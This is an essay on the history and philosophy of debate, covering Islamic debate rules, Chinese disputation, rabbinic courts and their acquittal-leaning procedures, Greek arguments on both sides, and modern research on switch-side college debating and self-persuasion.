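Young notes that al-Samarqandī argued that debates must be finite. The rules suggest how such an argument might go. Each time the opponent denies a premise, the proponent must prove it or lose. Each new proof has premises of its own, which the opponent may be able to deny, but the proponent can't produce new proofs forever. Eventually he either runs out and loses, or reaches premises that are evident or that the opponent has granted, which the opponent can't deny without being obstinate. The opponent's other attacks require evidence, which he will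 also run out of. If he offers a counter-proof, the roles reverse and the same limits apply.

The debate therefore ends when the opponent silences the proponent (*ifḥām*) or the proponent forces the opponent to concede (*ilzām*). Unlike Dharmakīrti, Taşköprüzade recognises no draw, because a proponent who fails to prove his thesis has lost. The thesis may still be true, since his failure shows only that he couldn't prove it in that debate.

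The argument also assumes that both sides can recognise an evident premise. The philosopher may find it evident that a complete cause has no delayed effect, while the theologian finds it merely familiar. Al-Samarqandī reduces this problem by applying different standards of proof to different subjects. In a passage that Young translates, al-Samarqandī ranks the sciences by the strength of their proofs, from grammar at the bottom through law, philosophy and astronomy to geometry at the top. A jurist need only show that his view is very probable, and his opponent may not demand a demonstration unless the jurist has promised one. This keeps an opponent from winning every legal debate by demanding certainty, but it helps less in metaphysics, where people disagree about what counts as proof.

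### Al-Ghazālī's complaint about debaters

Two centuries before al-Samarqandī, the theologian and jurist Abū Ḥāmid al-Ghazālī (died 1111) had explained how debate went wrong. *Beberapa Pandangan Imam al-Ghazālī Sekitar Masalah Perbezaan Pendapat (Ikhtilāf) dan Perdebatan Ilmiah* (Ahmad, 2023) summarises al-Ghazālī's history of the practice. The first caliphs were scholars who could give legal opinions themselves, but later rulers lacked the learning and had to appoint experts. When disputes about doctrine spread, people took up theology, saying they wanted to defend the faith. They misused its methods, which led to fanaticism, hostility and sometimes bloodshed. Other scholars turned to the differences between the schools of law.

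According to Ahmad, al-Ghazālī also held that a qualified jurist does not sin in reaching a view where the evidence is only probable, whereas theology has one right answer and missing it is a sin. A theologian who loses an argument therefore has more to fear than a jurist does, which may be one reason doctrinal debates became so bitter.

In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazālī allows debate only under certain conditions. Nobody should debate while neglecting a more pressing duty. The debaters should be able to reach their own judgments, since a man who must follow his school regardless gains nothing by finding it wrong. They should discuss cases that have arisen or probably will, and should prefer to meet in private, away from the powerful. Each should be like a man looking for a lost camel, who doesn't care whether he or somebody else finds it. The Ottoman logician Gelenbevī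 later expressed the same idea when he wrote that "it is not important through whose voice truth manifests".

Al-Ghazālī also wants debaters to let each other change arguments. Legal theorists were often stricter. Young reports that the jurist Molla Fenârî lets a proponent bring a new proof that intoxication is the reason for a ruling, but that the proponent loses if he replaces intoxication with a different reason for the same ruling. Taşköprüzade is closer to al-Ghazālī and lets a proponent whose proof has failed try another. The stricter rule has the same drawback as the Nyāya rule against shifting one's reason.

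Al-Ghazālī described the debaters around him as envious, proud and resentful. They looked for their rivals' faults, spoke ill of them behind their backs and took pleasure in their suffering. He says they hated nothing more than hearing the truth from an opponent. Some of his conditions address the causes of this behaviour. A private meeting, for example, removes the audience that a vain man wants to impress, but no rule can make him indifferent to whether he or his opponent finds the truth.

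### A modern debate format

ADAB, a research project at Ibn Haldun University in Istanbul, has used these rules to design an alternative to competitive student debating. In the preliminary version that Sadek and colleagues describe, one proponent and one opponent face each other instead of addressing the judge. They learn the exact motion fifteen minutes beforehand and spend up to ten minutes agreeing on its terms. They then argue for up to twenty minutes, using the three classical attacks, and no move may last longer than a minute. In the last four minutes, each assesses the whole exchange and may admit defeat or a change of mind.

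The format treats four faults as vices: doubting an evident premise without argument, insisting on a claim without support, usurpation, and attacking a thesis before hearing the case for it. A judge can spot all four by watching the debaters. But Sadek and colleagues hadn't settled how to award points or whether experienced debaters should defend their own convictions. They report no trials, so their work doesn't yet show whether the format makes debaters more honest or better at finding the truth.

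One-minute moves stop people from making speeches, but the debate may reach its time limit before somebody runs out of proofs, which is how a classical debate ends. If the two sides alternate and use their full minutes, each gets about ten moves. An opponent who denied both premises of every proof would use up the proponent's time during the third round of denials.

Young advised the project and recommended keeping most of the classical procedure, which scholars had tested for centuries. But he warned that those scholars shared sources of authority, including the Qur'an, that a mixed audience doesn't share. He thinks debaters could agree on a substitute, such as a constitution or a scientific consensus, and adapt the old tools of scriptural interpretation to it. The method also requires debaters to treat contradictions as unacceptable, so people who dispute that would need a different method.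 Debates in a new field such as climate policy may need more than the three attacks, because the debaters still have to agree on how to interpret collections of studies. Young suggests borrowing from the older *jadal* manuals for this.

His most serious concern is that anybody can abuse a method of debate, and that this one may work only for people sincere and humble enough to want the truth. He asks whether it could have any role in competitive politics, where the side that refuses to cheat will lose more often.

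## Who can judge a dispute, and what should become of the losing view

Under the Islamic rules, a debate can end without a judge if both sides recognise when a premise is evident. If they don't, somebody else has to decide or the dispute stays open. Philosophers in early China disagreed about whether anybody else could decide. The rabbis ran courts, so they assumed that somebody must, and they thought harder about what to do with the losing view.

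### Winning as fitting the facts

Disputes in early China often took place in front of a ruler. Fraser (2012), in *Distinctions, judgment, and reasoning in classical Chinese thought*, traces them partly to lawsuits and partly to the speeches by which advisers tried to change policy. The Mohists, followers of the fifth-century BCE thinker Mozi, gave the most exact account of disputation (*biàn*) in the Canons, a set of brief statements probably written between the late fourth and the mid-third century BCE. In Fraser's translation, disputation is "contending over converses", and winning is "fitting the thing".

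Suppose two people see an animal in a field. One says it's an ox, and the other says it isn't. Exactly one of them is right, and that person wins. If one says "ox" and the other says "horse", the Mohists don't count this as disputation, because both are wrong if the animal is a donkey. *Chinese Logic* (Graham, 1967) gives the opposite case, in which one person says "puppy", the other says "dog", and both may be right.

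On this definition, a person who calls an ox an ox has won even if the whole court sides with his opponent. The court still needs a way to identify the winner. The Mohists did this by comparing the thing in dispute with a model, as someone might use a compass to check whether a shape is a circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons*, they also had a rule of fairness that a debater may not reject in the other side's case what he relies on in his own, or demand from the other side what he lacks himself.

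Models work well for oxen and circles, but the Mohists also had to defend their ethics. They believed in caring about everyone and in executing robbers. Critics objected that robbers are people, so killing robbers is killing people. The Mohists replied that a cart is wood, but riding in a cart isn't riding wood. Likewise, they said, a robber is a person, but killing robbers isn't killing people. The critics had their own parallel, in which a white horse is a horse and riding a white horse is riding a horse. This dispute has the form the Mohists required, because killing robbers either is or isn't killing people. But there is no model for deciding which parallel to follow, and the Mohists themselves warned that such parallels hold only up to a point.

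### Zhuangzi's argument against judges

The *Zhuangzi*, a collection named after a philosopher of the fourth century BCE, contains an argument that nobody can settle such disputes. Suppose you and I argue and you beat me. Are you then right? If we can't tell, we might ask a third person, and there are four kinds to choose from:

1. someone who agrees with you;
2. someone who agrees with me;
3. someone who disagrees with us both;
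4. someone who agrees with us both.

The writer asks how each of these people could settle the matter. He concludes that neither you, nor I, nor the third person can know, and asks whether we should wait for yet another person. Socrates made a similar argument by cases against having an umpire, but his cases concerned the umpire's wisdom rather than the umpire's beliefs.

If the dispute has the Mohist form, the last two kinds of judge are ruled out, because nobody can consistently accept or reject both "ox" and "not an ox". They are possible in looser disputes, such as those between Confucians and Mohists that the *Zhuangzi* mentions. Suppose a Confucian says a son should mourn his father for three years, and a Mohist says three months. A judge who thinks one year is right disagrees with both, and may still be able to show them why.

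The first two cases are harder, but they depend on when the judge comes to agree. If he agrees with you only after hearing us both, his agreement is his verdict, and it would be odd to reject it on that ground, since every judge agrees with his own verdict. The argument does work against a judge who had made up his mind beforehand, whose verdict is no better evidence than that of a medieval master bound by doctrine. But if a judge starts undecided and sides with the right party eight times in ten, his verdict for you multiplies the odds that you are right by 0.8/0.2, or four.

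A defender of the argument can ask how we know that the judge is right eight times in ten. We can check his rulings about oxen by going to look, but we would have to know the right answers about mourning before we could score him on it, and the Confucian and the Mohist would score him differently. The Mohist would count the work and wealth lost to long mourning, while the Confucian would ask what a son owes his father. Even an undecided judge has to use some standard, and choosing it may decide the case. The *Zhuangzi* illustrates this with the question of who knows the right place to live, a person or a loach, a fish that thrives in the damp places where people get backache.

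Zhuangzi's argument is therefore strong when people disagree about standards, but it doesn't show that all judges are equally bad. The Confucian and the Mohist can both see when a judge has misreported what they said or contradicted himself, and either would then have reason to look for another judge.

### Does the denial of winners refute itself?

Fraser notes in *Truth in Pre-Han Thought* that one Mohist Canon rejects the claim that disputation has no winners as not fitting the facts. Anyone who makes this claim is disputing with those who deny it. If he is right, he has won, so at least one dispute has a winner. The Mohists similarly argued that the statement "all statements are mistaken" implies that it is itself mistaken.

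This refutes the claim that no side is ever right, but Zhuangzi's argument about judges doesn't depend on it. He supposes that you have beaten me and asks whether you are right, so by "winning" he means beating an opponent, while the Mohists mean being right. Every proper dispute could have a winner in their sense even if no third party could ever show who it was. The claim about judges also doesn't refute itself. It implies that no judge can settle whether it is true, which is consistent with its being true.

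Zhuangzi's further conclusion that nobody can *know* who is right in a dispute is easier to attack. The Mohists dispute this conclusion, so if it is true, nobody can know that it is. It might still be true, but Zhuangzi couldn't claim to have established it.

He may not have wanted to. Most of the passage is questions, and elsewhere in the chapter he says he doesn't know whether he has said anything. Møllgaard reports in *Bungled discourse* that Graham himself recognised that the Mohists somehow missed the point when they tried to refute Zhuangzi by disputation. That may be fair to Zhuangzi as a writer, but a reader deciding whether to trust a judge needs a claim to assess, and the claim that no judge can help is too strong.

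### Defeating mouths and persuading hearts

The last chapter of the *Zhuangzi* makes a simpler complaint about professional disputers. In Fraser's translation, they "can defeat people's mouths, but cannot persuade their hearts". (Early Chinese writers regarded the heart as the organ of thought.) The chapter's main target is Hui Shi, a famous debater who wanted to make a name for himself by defeating people. Other disputers argued that chickens have three legs, and Gongsun Long argued that a white horse is not a horse. Graham explains that Gongsun Long treated this as a question about whether the two are identical, when the ordinary question is whether white horses are a kind of horse. A listener may have no reply ready and still be right to go on calling white horses horses.

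The listener's heart isn't a reliable judge either, because people can resist a good argument out of pride and accept a bad one out of vanity. In a passage from the third century BCE, which Fraser also translates, the winner of a good disputation keeps what he was defending and the loser gains what he was looking for, though the loser gains only if he was looking for the truth. Both try to make themselves clear. In harmful disputation, people twist each other's words and compete to see who gives up last.

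Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought disputation was necessary but second best. He believed that the sage kings of the past could correct bad doctrines by their authority, but that a gentleman in Xunzi's time had no power to command or punish and so had to argue. Xunzi wanted the gentleman to proceed in stages, first naming what he is talking about. If that fails, he should reach agreement on what the name refers to, and then explain his reasons. He should dispute only if the explanation fails too.

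Xunzi's reply to the slogan "to be insulted is not disgraceful" shows why the early stages matter. He distinguished social disgrace, a loss of standing, from moral disgrace, which a person brings on himself by acting badly. An insult can cause the first without the second. Once two people arguing about whether insults are disgraceful separate these meanings, they may find that they have nothing left to dispute and don't need a judge.

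For the disputes that remain, Xunzi held that people should speak with a benevolent heart, listen with a heart willing to learn, and judge with an impartial heart. They should ignore the crowd's praise and blame, and not play to the onlookers or court the powerful. Chen (2025) also finds in Xunzi the principles that debaters should respect one another's equal rights and accept a view sincerely, not because of outside pressure.

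The last principle fits badly with Xunzi's political views. He thought that using established words in a private sense was a crime like falsifying weights and measures, and he regretted that gentlemen could no longer prohibit bad doctrines. People can hardly accept a doctrine freely if the state punishes the alternatives. His idea of an impartial heart answers part of Zhuangzi's argument, since a judge can hold an opinion and still be ready to give it up. But the debaters can't inspect the judge's heart, and Xunzi expected an impartial person to accept the Confucian way eventually.

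### Disputes for the sake of heaven

The rabbis were Jewish scholars who interpreted religious law in Palestine and Babylonia. They compiled the Mishnah, a collection of legal opinions, in about 200 CE, and the two Talmuds record later discussions of it. *Avot*, a part of the Mishnah devoted to ethics, distinguishes disputes "for the sake of heaven", which will endure, from all others, which will not. It cites the dispute between Hillel and Shammai, two teachers who lived around the start of the Common Era, as an example of the first kind, and that of Korah and his followers, who rebelled against Moses in the Bible, as an example of the second.

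Praising a dispute because it will last seems strange, but Obadiah of Bertinoro, a fifteenth-century commentator, suggested that the word for "end" here means "purpose". On this reading, people who argue for heaven's sake are trying to reach the truth, and the truth endures. Everyone else still has to guess at their motives. Korah said that the whole people was holy and asked why Moses set himself above them, which is a respectable argument even if Korah only wanted power.

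The Babylonian Talmud (*Eruvin* 13b) gives a standard based on behavior that other people can observe. The House of Hillel and the House of Shammai, schools named for two teachers, argued for three years about whose rulings were the law. Then a heavenly voice announced that both views were the words of the living God, but that the law followed the House of Hillel. The Talmud explains that the law followed them because they were gentle and patient, studied the House of Shammai's rulings as well as their own, and stated the other side's view first.

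These reasons don't show that the House of Hillel were right, and according to another Talmudic passage, the House of Shammai were the sharper of the two. But a school that studies its rivals' arguments is more likely to discover its own mistakes. In one case in the Mishnah, the House of Hillel held that a woman who came home and said her husband had died could remarry on her word only if she had come from the harvest, because they had heard the ruling only about such a case. The House of Shammai replied that earlier teachers had mentioned the harvest only because the case happened to arise there. The House of Hillel changed their minds and taught their rivals' view.

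A rule that rewards humility also gives people a reason to fake it. Stating the opposing view first is harder to fake if the opponents are there to say whether the statement is accurate.

### Why record the view that lost?

The rabbis normally decided the law by majority, yet the Mishnah is full of opinions that lost. In *Eduyot*, another part of the Mishnah, they gave two reasons for this:

- A later court may prefer the minority opinion and rely on it. The passage adds that a court can overturn another court's decision only if it is greater in both wisdom and number.
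- Rabbi Judah gave nearly the opposite reason. If somebody later says that he received a certain tradition, others can tell him that what he heard was the rejected view.

The Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* describes these two views as an "open" and a "closed" Mishnah. On the first view, the record lets later generations correct a mistake by the majority, because it preserves an alternative that might otherwise be forgotten. On the second, it keeps them from mistaking a stray tradition for the law. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6* notes that Rabbi Judah's opinion about minority opinions is itself a minority opinion.

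The same record of a losing view can help readers avoid the view or revive it, because either way they have to know that it lost. The record is less useful for correcting mistakes when it leaves out the reasons, as the Mishnah often does, because a later court then learns that somebody disagreed but has to work out why.

*Eduyot* also considers what the person who lost should do. The sages offered to make Akavia ben Mehalalel head of the court if he would withdraw four of his rulings. He refused because he didn't want people to think he had changed his mind to gain power. But when he was dying, he told his son to give up the same rulings. When the son asked why he hadn't done so himself, Akavia answered that he and his opponents had each heard their rulings from a majority, so each had kept to what he had received. The son had heard one view only from his father and the other from many people.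 Akavia was consistent in keeping a view that he told his son to abandon, because they had different evidence. His refusal also shows why offering a reward for a concession can make the concession worthless as evidence.

### The oven of Akhnai

In the best-known Talmudic story about a verdict (*Bava Metzia* 59b), the majority overrules what looks like proof. The dispute concerns an oven cut into sections and put back together with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer says it can't become ritually impure because it is no longer a whole vessel, and the other sages disagree. Eliezer gives every argument he has, and the sages reject them all.

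Eliezer then says that if he is right, a carob tree will prove it, and the tree moves a hundred cubits. The sages reply that a carob tree proves nothing. A stream flows backwards, and they reject that too. The walls of the study house begin to lean, and Rabbi Joshua tells them to stay out of an argument between scholars. Finally a heavenly voice asks why the sages dispute with Eliezer, when he is right about the law in every case. Joshua stands up and quotes the Bible, "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God already gave the law at Sinai, and that it is written there to follow the majority. Later somebody asks the prophet Elijah what God did at that moment. Elijah answers that God laughed and said that his children had defeated him.

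The sages had good reason to ignore the tree, because a miracle shows that Eliezer has unusual powers or allies, not that a sectioned oven is no longer a vessel. A court that accepted miracles as evidence would also reward whoever was best at producing them. The voice is stronger evidence, because in the story it really comes from heaven, and God knows what he meant by the law. Joshua's reply makes sense only if the sages' task was to rule by the procedure God gave them, so that their vote became law even if God would have ruled otherwise. The Mohists would have said that Eliezer won, because his view fitted the facts.

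This answer suits a legal question, where people need one rule about ovens and a procedure for reaching it, but a vote on the number of stars could still be wrong. Even in law the answer is difficult to sustain, because the rabbis accepted a heavenly voice that favoured the House of Hillel. The Talmud addresses this conflict elsewhere and treats Joshua's refusal to heed such a voice as one opinion among others.

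After God laughs, the sages burn everything that Eliezer had declared pure and place him under a ban. Crops fail, and the head of the court, Eliezer's brother-in-law, eventually dies after Eliezer pours out his grief in prayer. The Talmud tells the story in a discussion of the harm people do with words, so its editors could think both that the majority was entitled to decide and that it treated Eliezer cruelly. The Mishnah still records Eliezer's opinion about the oven.

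### Courts that lean towards acquittal

A court that wrongly orders someone to pay a debt can order the money returned, but it can't undo an execution. Tshurtön's rules in Tibet penalised an arbiter for judging wrongly, whereas the rabbis designed procedures for capital trials that made wrongful convictions less likely. A civil case needed three judges and a capital case twenty-three. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.4.1* lists several other differences between civil and capital procedure, and more come from nearby passages of the Mishnah and from the Talmud.

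| Rule in capital cases | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| The judges begin with points in favour of the accused. | They settle on guilt before anyone has looked for a defence. |
| The least senior judges speak first. | Junior judges copy their seniors. |
| Conviction needs a majority of two, acquittal a majority of one. | One judge's mistake sends somebody to his death. |
| A judge may switch from conviction to acquittal but not back, and a court may reverse only a conviction. | Colleagues wear down a judge who has doubts, or a court tries somebody again until it convicts him. |
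| The court may acquit on the same day but must wait until the next day to convict. | The judges convict in haste. |
| If all the judges vote to convict, the accused goes free. | Nobody has made the case for the accused. |

The court also listened to people who were not judges, but mostly when they argued for acquittal. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.5.4*, a student with an argument for acquittal sat among the judges for the rest of the day, but the judges silenced a student who wanted to argue for conviction. If the judges put off the verdict, they restated their votes the next morning. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.5.5*, two clerks correct any judge who misremembers his vote.

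Suppose the accused is innocent and each judge, voting independently, has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly voting to convict. If a simple majority of twenty-three judges were enough, the court would convict him 2.1 per cent of the time. Under the Mishnah's rule, as Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.5.5* explains, conviction needs at least thirteen votes against ten. If the vote is twelve to eleven for conviction, the Mishnah has the court add judges two at a time, up to a total of seventy-one, until one side has the majority it needs. This lowers the chance of a wrongful conviction, the worse error, to about 0.9 per cent. If the accused is guilty and the judges are equally reliable, the chance of a wrongful acquittal rises from 2.1 to 2.7 per cent.

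These figures depend on the judges' independence. If they all copied the first speaker, twenty-three judges would be no more reliable than one, and the risk of wrongly voting to convict would return to 30 per cent. Panels of judges in AI debate face the same problem if the models make the same errors. Having the master speak last is meant to prevent copying. The Talmud bases this order on a pun, reading the word for "dispute" in Exodus as "master", so that the verse forbids a judge to contradict his master. If the juniors speak first, they can say what they think without breaking the rule. In civil and purity cases, however, the greatest judge speaks first, according to *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 4 Mishnah 2*.

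The strangest rule is that the court must acquit if every judge votes to convict. The Talmud explains that the court delays a conviction overnight so that somebody can find an argument for the accused, and that if no judge has found one already, none is likely to by morning. Unanimity can be a bad sign. If each judge has a 70 per cent chance of recognising that a guilty man is guilty, twenty-three independent judges will all do so less than once in three thousand trials, so a unanimous court has probably been copying or has given in to public anger. But in an easy case, where each judge has a 95 per cent chance of recognising guilt, they will all agree about three times in ten. Taken literally, the rule would then free many of the people who are most obviously guilty. One judge could prevent this by voting to acquit as a formality, but then the vote would no longer show that anybody had found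 a defence.

Nobody knows how far real courts followed these procedures. By the time the rabbis compiled the Mishnah, the Romans had long since taken away most of the courts' power to execute people. The rabbis also discussed the harm such caution could do. Elsewhere in the Mishnah, Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva say that if they had sat on the high court, nobody would ever have been put to death. Rabban Simeon ben Gamaliel replies that they would have increased the number of murderers in Israel.

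## Does arguing both sides improve judgment or corrupt it?

A court can assign a defender who thinks the accused is guilty. Some Greek teachers of argument went further and had the same person argue for a view and then against it. Supporters say this makes people fairer because they have to find the best case for a view they dislike, while critics say it teaches people to argue for anything.

### Are good and bad the same?

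According to an ancient biographer, Protagoras was the first to say that every matter has two opposed arguments. His collection of such arguments is lost, but a short anonymous treatise called the *Dissoi Logoi* ("double arguments") survives. *On the Unity of the Dissoi Logoi* (Wolfsdorf, 2020) supports the usual date for the treatise, within about a decade of the end of the Peloponnesian War in 404 BCE. The best evidence is that the treatise's writer calls Sparta's victory over Athens the most recent of the wars he discusses.

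The first chapter asks whether good and bad are the same thing. The writer first sides with people who say they are. Food and drink are bad for a sick person but good for a healthy person who needs them. Illness is bad for the patient but good for the doctor.

He then argues, again in the first person, that good and bad are different. If your parents have done you a great deal of good, you owe them a great deal of good in return. If good and bad were the same, you would also owe them a great deal of harm.

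These arguments don't really conflict. The first shows that one thing can be good for one person and bad for another, but this doesn't make good and bad the same. A tree can be to the left of one house and to the right of another, and left and right are still different. As in Socrates' argument against Polus, the confusion comes from leaving out "for whom". A student who wrote only the first speech might miss this, but he could hardly write both without wondering what "the same" meant. Arguing both sides helps here because it exposes an ambiguity. It would help less if the question depended on unknown facts.

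### Carneades in Rome

By the third century BCE, Plato's own school, the Academy, had taken up arguing both sides. Its leaders were now sceptics, who argued that a false impression can look exactly like a true one. For example, someone who meets an identical twin can't tell from his face which twin he is. The sceptics concluded that a wise person should not treat any opinion as certain, and that finding strong reasons on both sides makes it easier to withhold judgment.

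Plato feared that people who spend their time on opposed arguments would come to hate argument. The sceptics wanted people to lose confidence in their opinions but keep inquiring. A student who has seen twenty arguments fail, however, could as easily conclude that the twenty-first isn't worth hearing.

In 155 BCE Athens sent Carneades, then head of the Academy, to Rome with two other philosophers to ask the Senate to reduce a fine. According to the traditional story, he praised justice in a public speech one day and attacked it the next. The fullest account comes from Lactantius, a Christian author who wrote more than four centuries later and relied on Cicero's *Republic*, and some historians doubt the story. In the speech against justice, Carneades says that to be just, the Romans would have to give back everything they had conquered and return to living in huts. He also argues that justice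 looks like stupidity, because a just man in a shipwreck would drown rather than take a plank from somebody weaker.

Cato the Elder, a senator famous for his strict morals, urged the Senate to settle the matter quickly and send the philosophers home. One Roman author reports his complaint that it was hard to tell where the truth lay when Carneades was arguing. Lactantius says Carneades didn't think justice was bad and only wanted to show that its defenders had no secure arguments for it. But a young Roman who forgot Carneades' first speech, for justice, and remembered the example of the plank from his speech against it might have concluded that acting justly is foolish.

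Carneades thought some opinions were better than others, and he allowed people to act on what seemed plausible after they had checked it. For example, a man who sees a coil in a dark room may take it for a snake. When it doesn't move, he starts to think it is a rope, but snakes also lie still in the cold, so he prods it with a stick. Cicero, who studied under a later head of the Academy, treated speeches for and against a view as a similar check. He says in the *Tusculan Disputations* that arguing both sides is the only way to discover what is most probable on each subject, and also the best practice for a speaker.

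This works only if the speaker argues each side equally well. Carneades apparently did, because Clitomachus, his pupil and later successor, said he could never find out what Carneades believed. Cicero thought students benefit from not knowing their teacher's view. In *On the Nature of the Gods*, he says that a teacher's authority often stops them from using their own judgment, and he waits until the last sentence to say which speaker he finds more convincing.

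### Switching sides in the Cold War

American colleges turned arguing both sides into a sport. Yale challenged Harvard to a debate in 1892, and other universities soon joined in. In a 1910 editorial, *To the Debaters*, the Harvard Crimson congratulated the university's teams on persuading judges of both sides of a question, but remarked that nobody now knew whether an income tax was right or wrong. Theodore Roosevelt, quoted in Rivkin's *Words and Gestures in an Uncrowded Room*, wanted colleges to produce "young men with ardent convictions on the side of the right" instead of people who could argue for either side. Harvard's judges had instructions to reward skill, "not … the intrinsic merit of the side".

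As tournaments spread, more students had to switch sides, supporting the year's topic in half of their preliminary rounds and opposing it in the other half. The topic for 1954–55 was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China. Greene and Hicks report in *Debating Conviction* that the military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to debate it, as did a group of teachers' colleges, but the national debate committee kept the topic. Some people feared that speaking for recognition would make students more open to communist propaganda, and at least one debate director worried that others would mistake his students for communists and investigate them.

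In 1957 Richard Murphy, a speech teacher, objected to having students argue both sides. He considered debate a form of public speaking and held that a "public statement is a public commitment", so students should not have to say things they don't believe. Defenders replied that a tournament is more like a laboratory, where students can safely try out ideas. In 1966 Dennis Day went further and argued that fanatics threaten democracy more than insincere students do. He thought students who had to argue against their own convictions would learn to express other people's and become committed to free debate as a way of making decisions.

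Murphy's charge is weak as a complaint about deception, because everyone at a tournament knows the organisers assign the sides. It is stronger as a complaint about habits. Merry argued that Aristotle's questioner is driven to cheat because he can't choose his conclusion, and an assigned debater is in the same position. Somebody who spends four years making the best of whatever side he gets may become less troubled by bad arguments. Day's claim about tolerance is also a prediction about habits, and neither man could settle it by discussing what sincerity means.

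In 2005, Greene and Hicks criticised Day's defence, arguing that it would have students move their conviction from particular policies to debate itself. They compare this to the way educated professionals present their judgments as impartial, and they argue that during the Cold War it helped Americans think of their country as exceptionally free. They don't conclude that students should argue only for what they believe. Other debate scholars replied that switching sides breaks down the habit of dividing people into "us" and "them", and that the decision to keep the China topic may have helped restrain Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign. Greene and Hicks answered that these scholars were treating every strong conviction as fanaticism.

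They are right that people can have strong convictions without being fanatics. But their history of the practice doesn't tell us whether it improves anyone's judgment, because a practice can support a nation's flattering view of itself and still teach something to the people who take part.

Another objection is that a student who has experienced racism gives up more by treating it as a detached topic than a student who has only read about it. Greene and Hicks report Lawrence Grandpre's complaint that tournament debate treats black suffering as a reason for or against a policy, and the irony that white students can use black radical writings to defeat black opponents. *The Project and Switch Side Debate*, a University of Georgia reply to activist teams, considers whether students would have to defend slavery if that were the topic. It answers that students can try out an argument without believing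 it, and that doing so helps them refute it later, though some might refuse on grounds of conscience. It adds that the actual topic that year was whether to reduce America's nuclear weapons, and that any student should be able to find something to say on each side. This defence works for topics that thoughtful people dispute, but not for every topic somebody could propose.

Debaters have also used the criticism to win. Teams had begun to quote Greene and Hicks during tournaments, so *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on the debate coaches' blog The 3NR, collects replies to them. A team could presumably attack the practice of arguing both sides in one round and defend it in the next.

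### What assigned sides do to beliefs

A Harvard debater told Rivkin in the 1950s, "You don't adopt a set of beliefs that you don't accept." Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this claim at four international tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions. In each round, the organisers announced a motion and randomly assigned the sides. Debaters prepared for fifteen minutes, answered a survey, debated for about an hour and answered a second survey before hearing the result.

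One motion was that the European Union should not have introduced freedom of movement. The researchers measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters estimated the probability of a claim that would help one side, such as that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's open-border area did more harm than good.
- **Confidence.** They estimated the chance that the side supporting the motion would win at least half of the parallel debates. Their own debate didn't count, so this measured faith in the case rather than in themselves.
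- **Attitudes.** They divided money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the motion.

Because the sides were assigned at random, any consistent difference between the two groups must come from the assignment. These are the average gaps between debaters for and against the motions. Both confidence figures are from the online tournaments, the only ones where the researchers measured confidence after the debate.

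| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0–100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence (0–100, online only) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Attitudes (nine steps) | 0.1 steps, not significant | 0.2 steps |

Fifteen minutes of preparation was therefore enough to change people's beliefs about facts, and hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly change them back. The changes during the debate were too small to distinguish from chance, though the study could have missed a modest one. Debaters did listen to the other side, and at the online tournaments the average number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Much of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

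The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among more experienced debaters and 10 among less experienced ones, but the gap in confidence was about the same in both groups. The tournaments' judges knew about the problem. On average, they predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs online, and the actual gap was 7.8.

The researchers paid for accuracy. If r is the probability a debater reports, and R is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, her chance of winning a prize was

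1 − (R − r)².

Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on the bias, but the larger prize was probably too weak a test to tell us whether debaters could correct themselves if it mattered. A debater who should believe the probability is p but reports r lowers her chance of winning the prize by (r − p)² on average. The online gap was 7.8 points, so the average debater had shifted by only about 4. That shift lowers the chance of winning by 0.04², or 0.0016, which is worth 8 cents when the prize is 50 euros. Some debaters shifted more and lost more. Schwardmann and colleagues put the average loss at about 2 euros by comparing debaters with judges, who had no side to defend, but the judges may also have known more.

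Debaters may even benefit from the bias. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and Self-Persuasion* (2020) describes earlier laboratory work in which people who learnt that they could earn money by persuading others became more confident about their own test results. In that work, confidence also made people more persuasive. At the tournaments, speakers whose beliefs suited their assigned side scored slightly higher, though the evidence for this was weak.

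Another result supports Day's view. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched a motion gave estimates 4.6 points more favourable to it than other debaters did. Afterwards the gap was 1.4 points. Many debaters had just argued against their own politics, so assigning sides may have weakened their political disagreement while creating a new one. There was no comparison group that waited an hour without debating, so we can't be sure that debating caused the change.

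The experiment also differed from Carneades's practice in that each debater argued only one side of each motion. If debaters had argued the other side an hour later, the two shifts might have cancelled out, or the second might have replaced the first. American students who debate both sides of one topic all year would be good subjects for testing this.

### Does debate training improve reasoning?

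In 1999 Mike Allen and colleagues combined earlier studies of communication courses and competitive speaking, and found that students who took part did better on tests of critical thinking. But students choose to join debate teams, and those who enjoy arguing may already reason well. Many of the debaters in the tournament experiment had years of practice and past successes, so we can't infer from their results what debating would do for an average student.

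Beth Schueler and Katherine Larned compared Boston students' results before and after they joined a debate team, which controls for lasting differences between debaters and other students. English scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations, mostly on questions that required analysis, and students who had been doing badly gained most. But students may have joined just as they were becoming more interested in school. The teams also gave them coaching and a great deal of reading, so the gain may have little to do with arguing both sides. Even Tibetan monks who had debated daily for years showed no clear advantage on an unfamiliar logic task.

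### What the audience gains

The philosopher Agnes Callard objects to debate because debaters are always trying to convince a third party. In Nautilus' *The Pretense of Political Debate*, an excerpt from her 2025 book *Open Socrates*, she recommends Socrates' alternative, in which two people ignore everybody else and each tries to persuade the other or be persuaded. That is good advice for people who want to improve their own beliefs, but in many debates the third party has to decide. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *Opposing Orthodoxy about Heterodoxy* (2025), Dan Demetriou suggests that fighting to win probably doesn't bring the fighters closer to the truth but may help onlookers. Kenny Easwaran agrees that stubborn participants can give onlookers more views and evidence to compare, but asks how often this happens.

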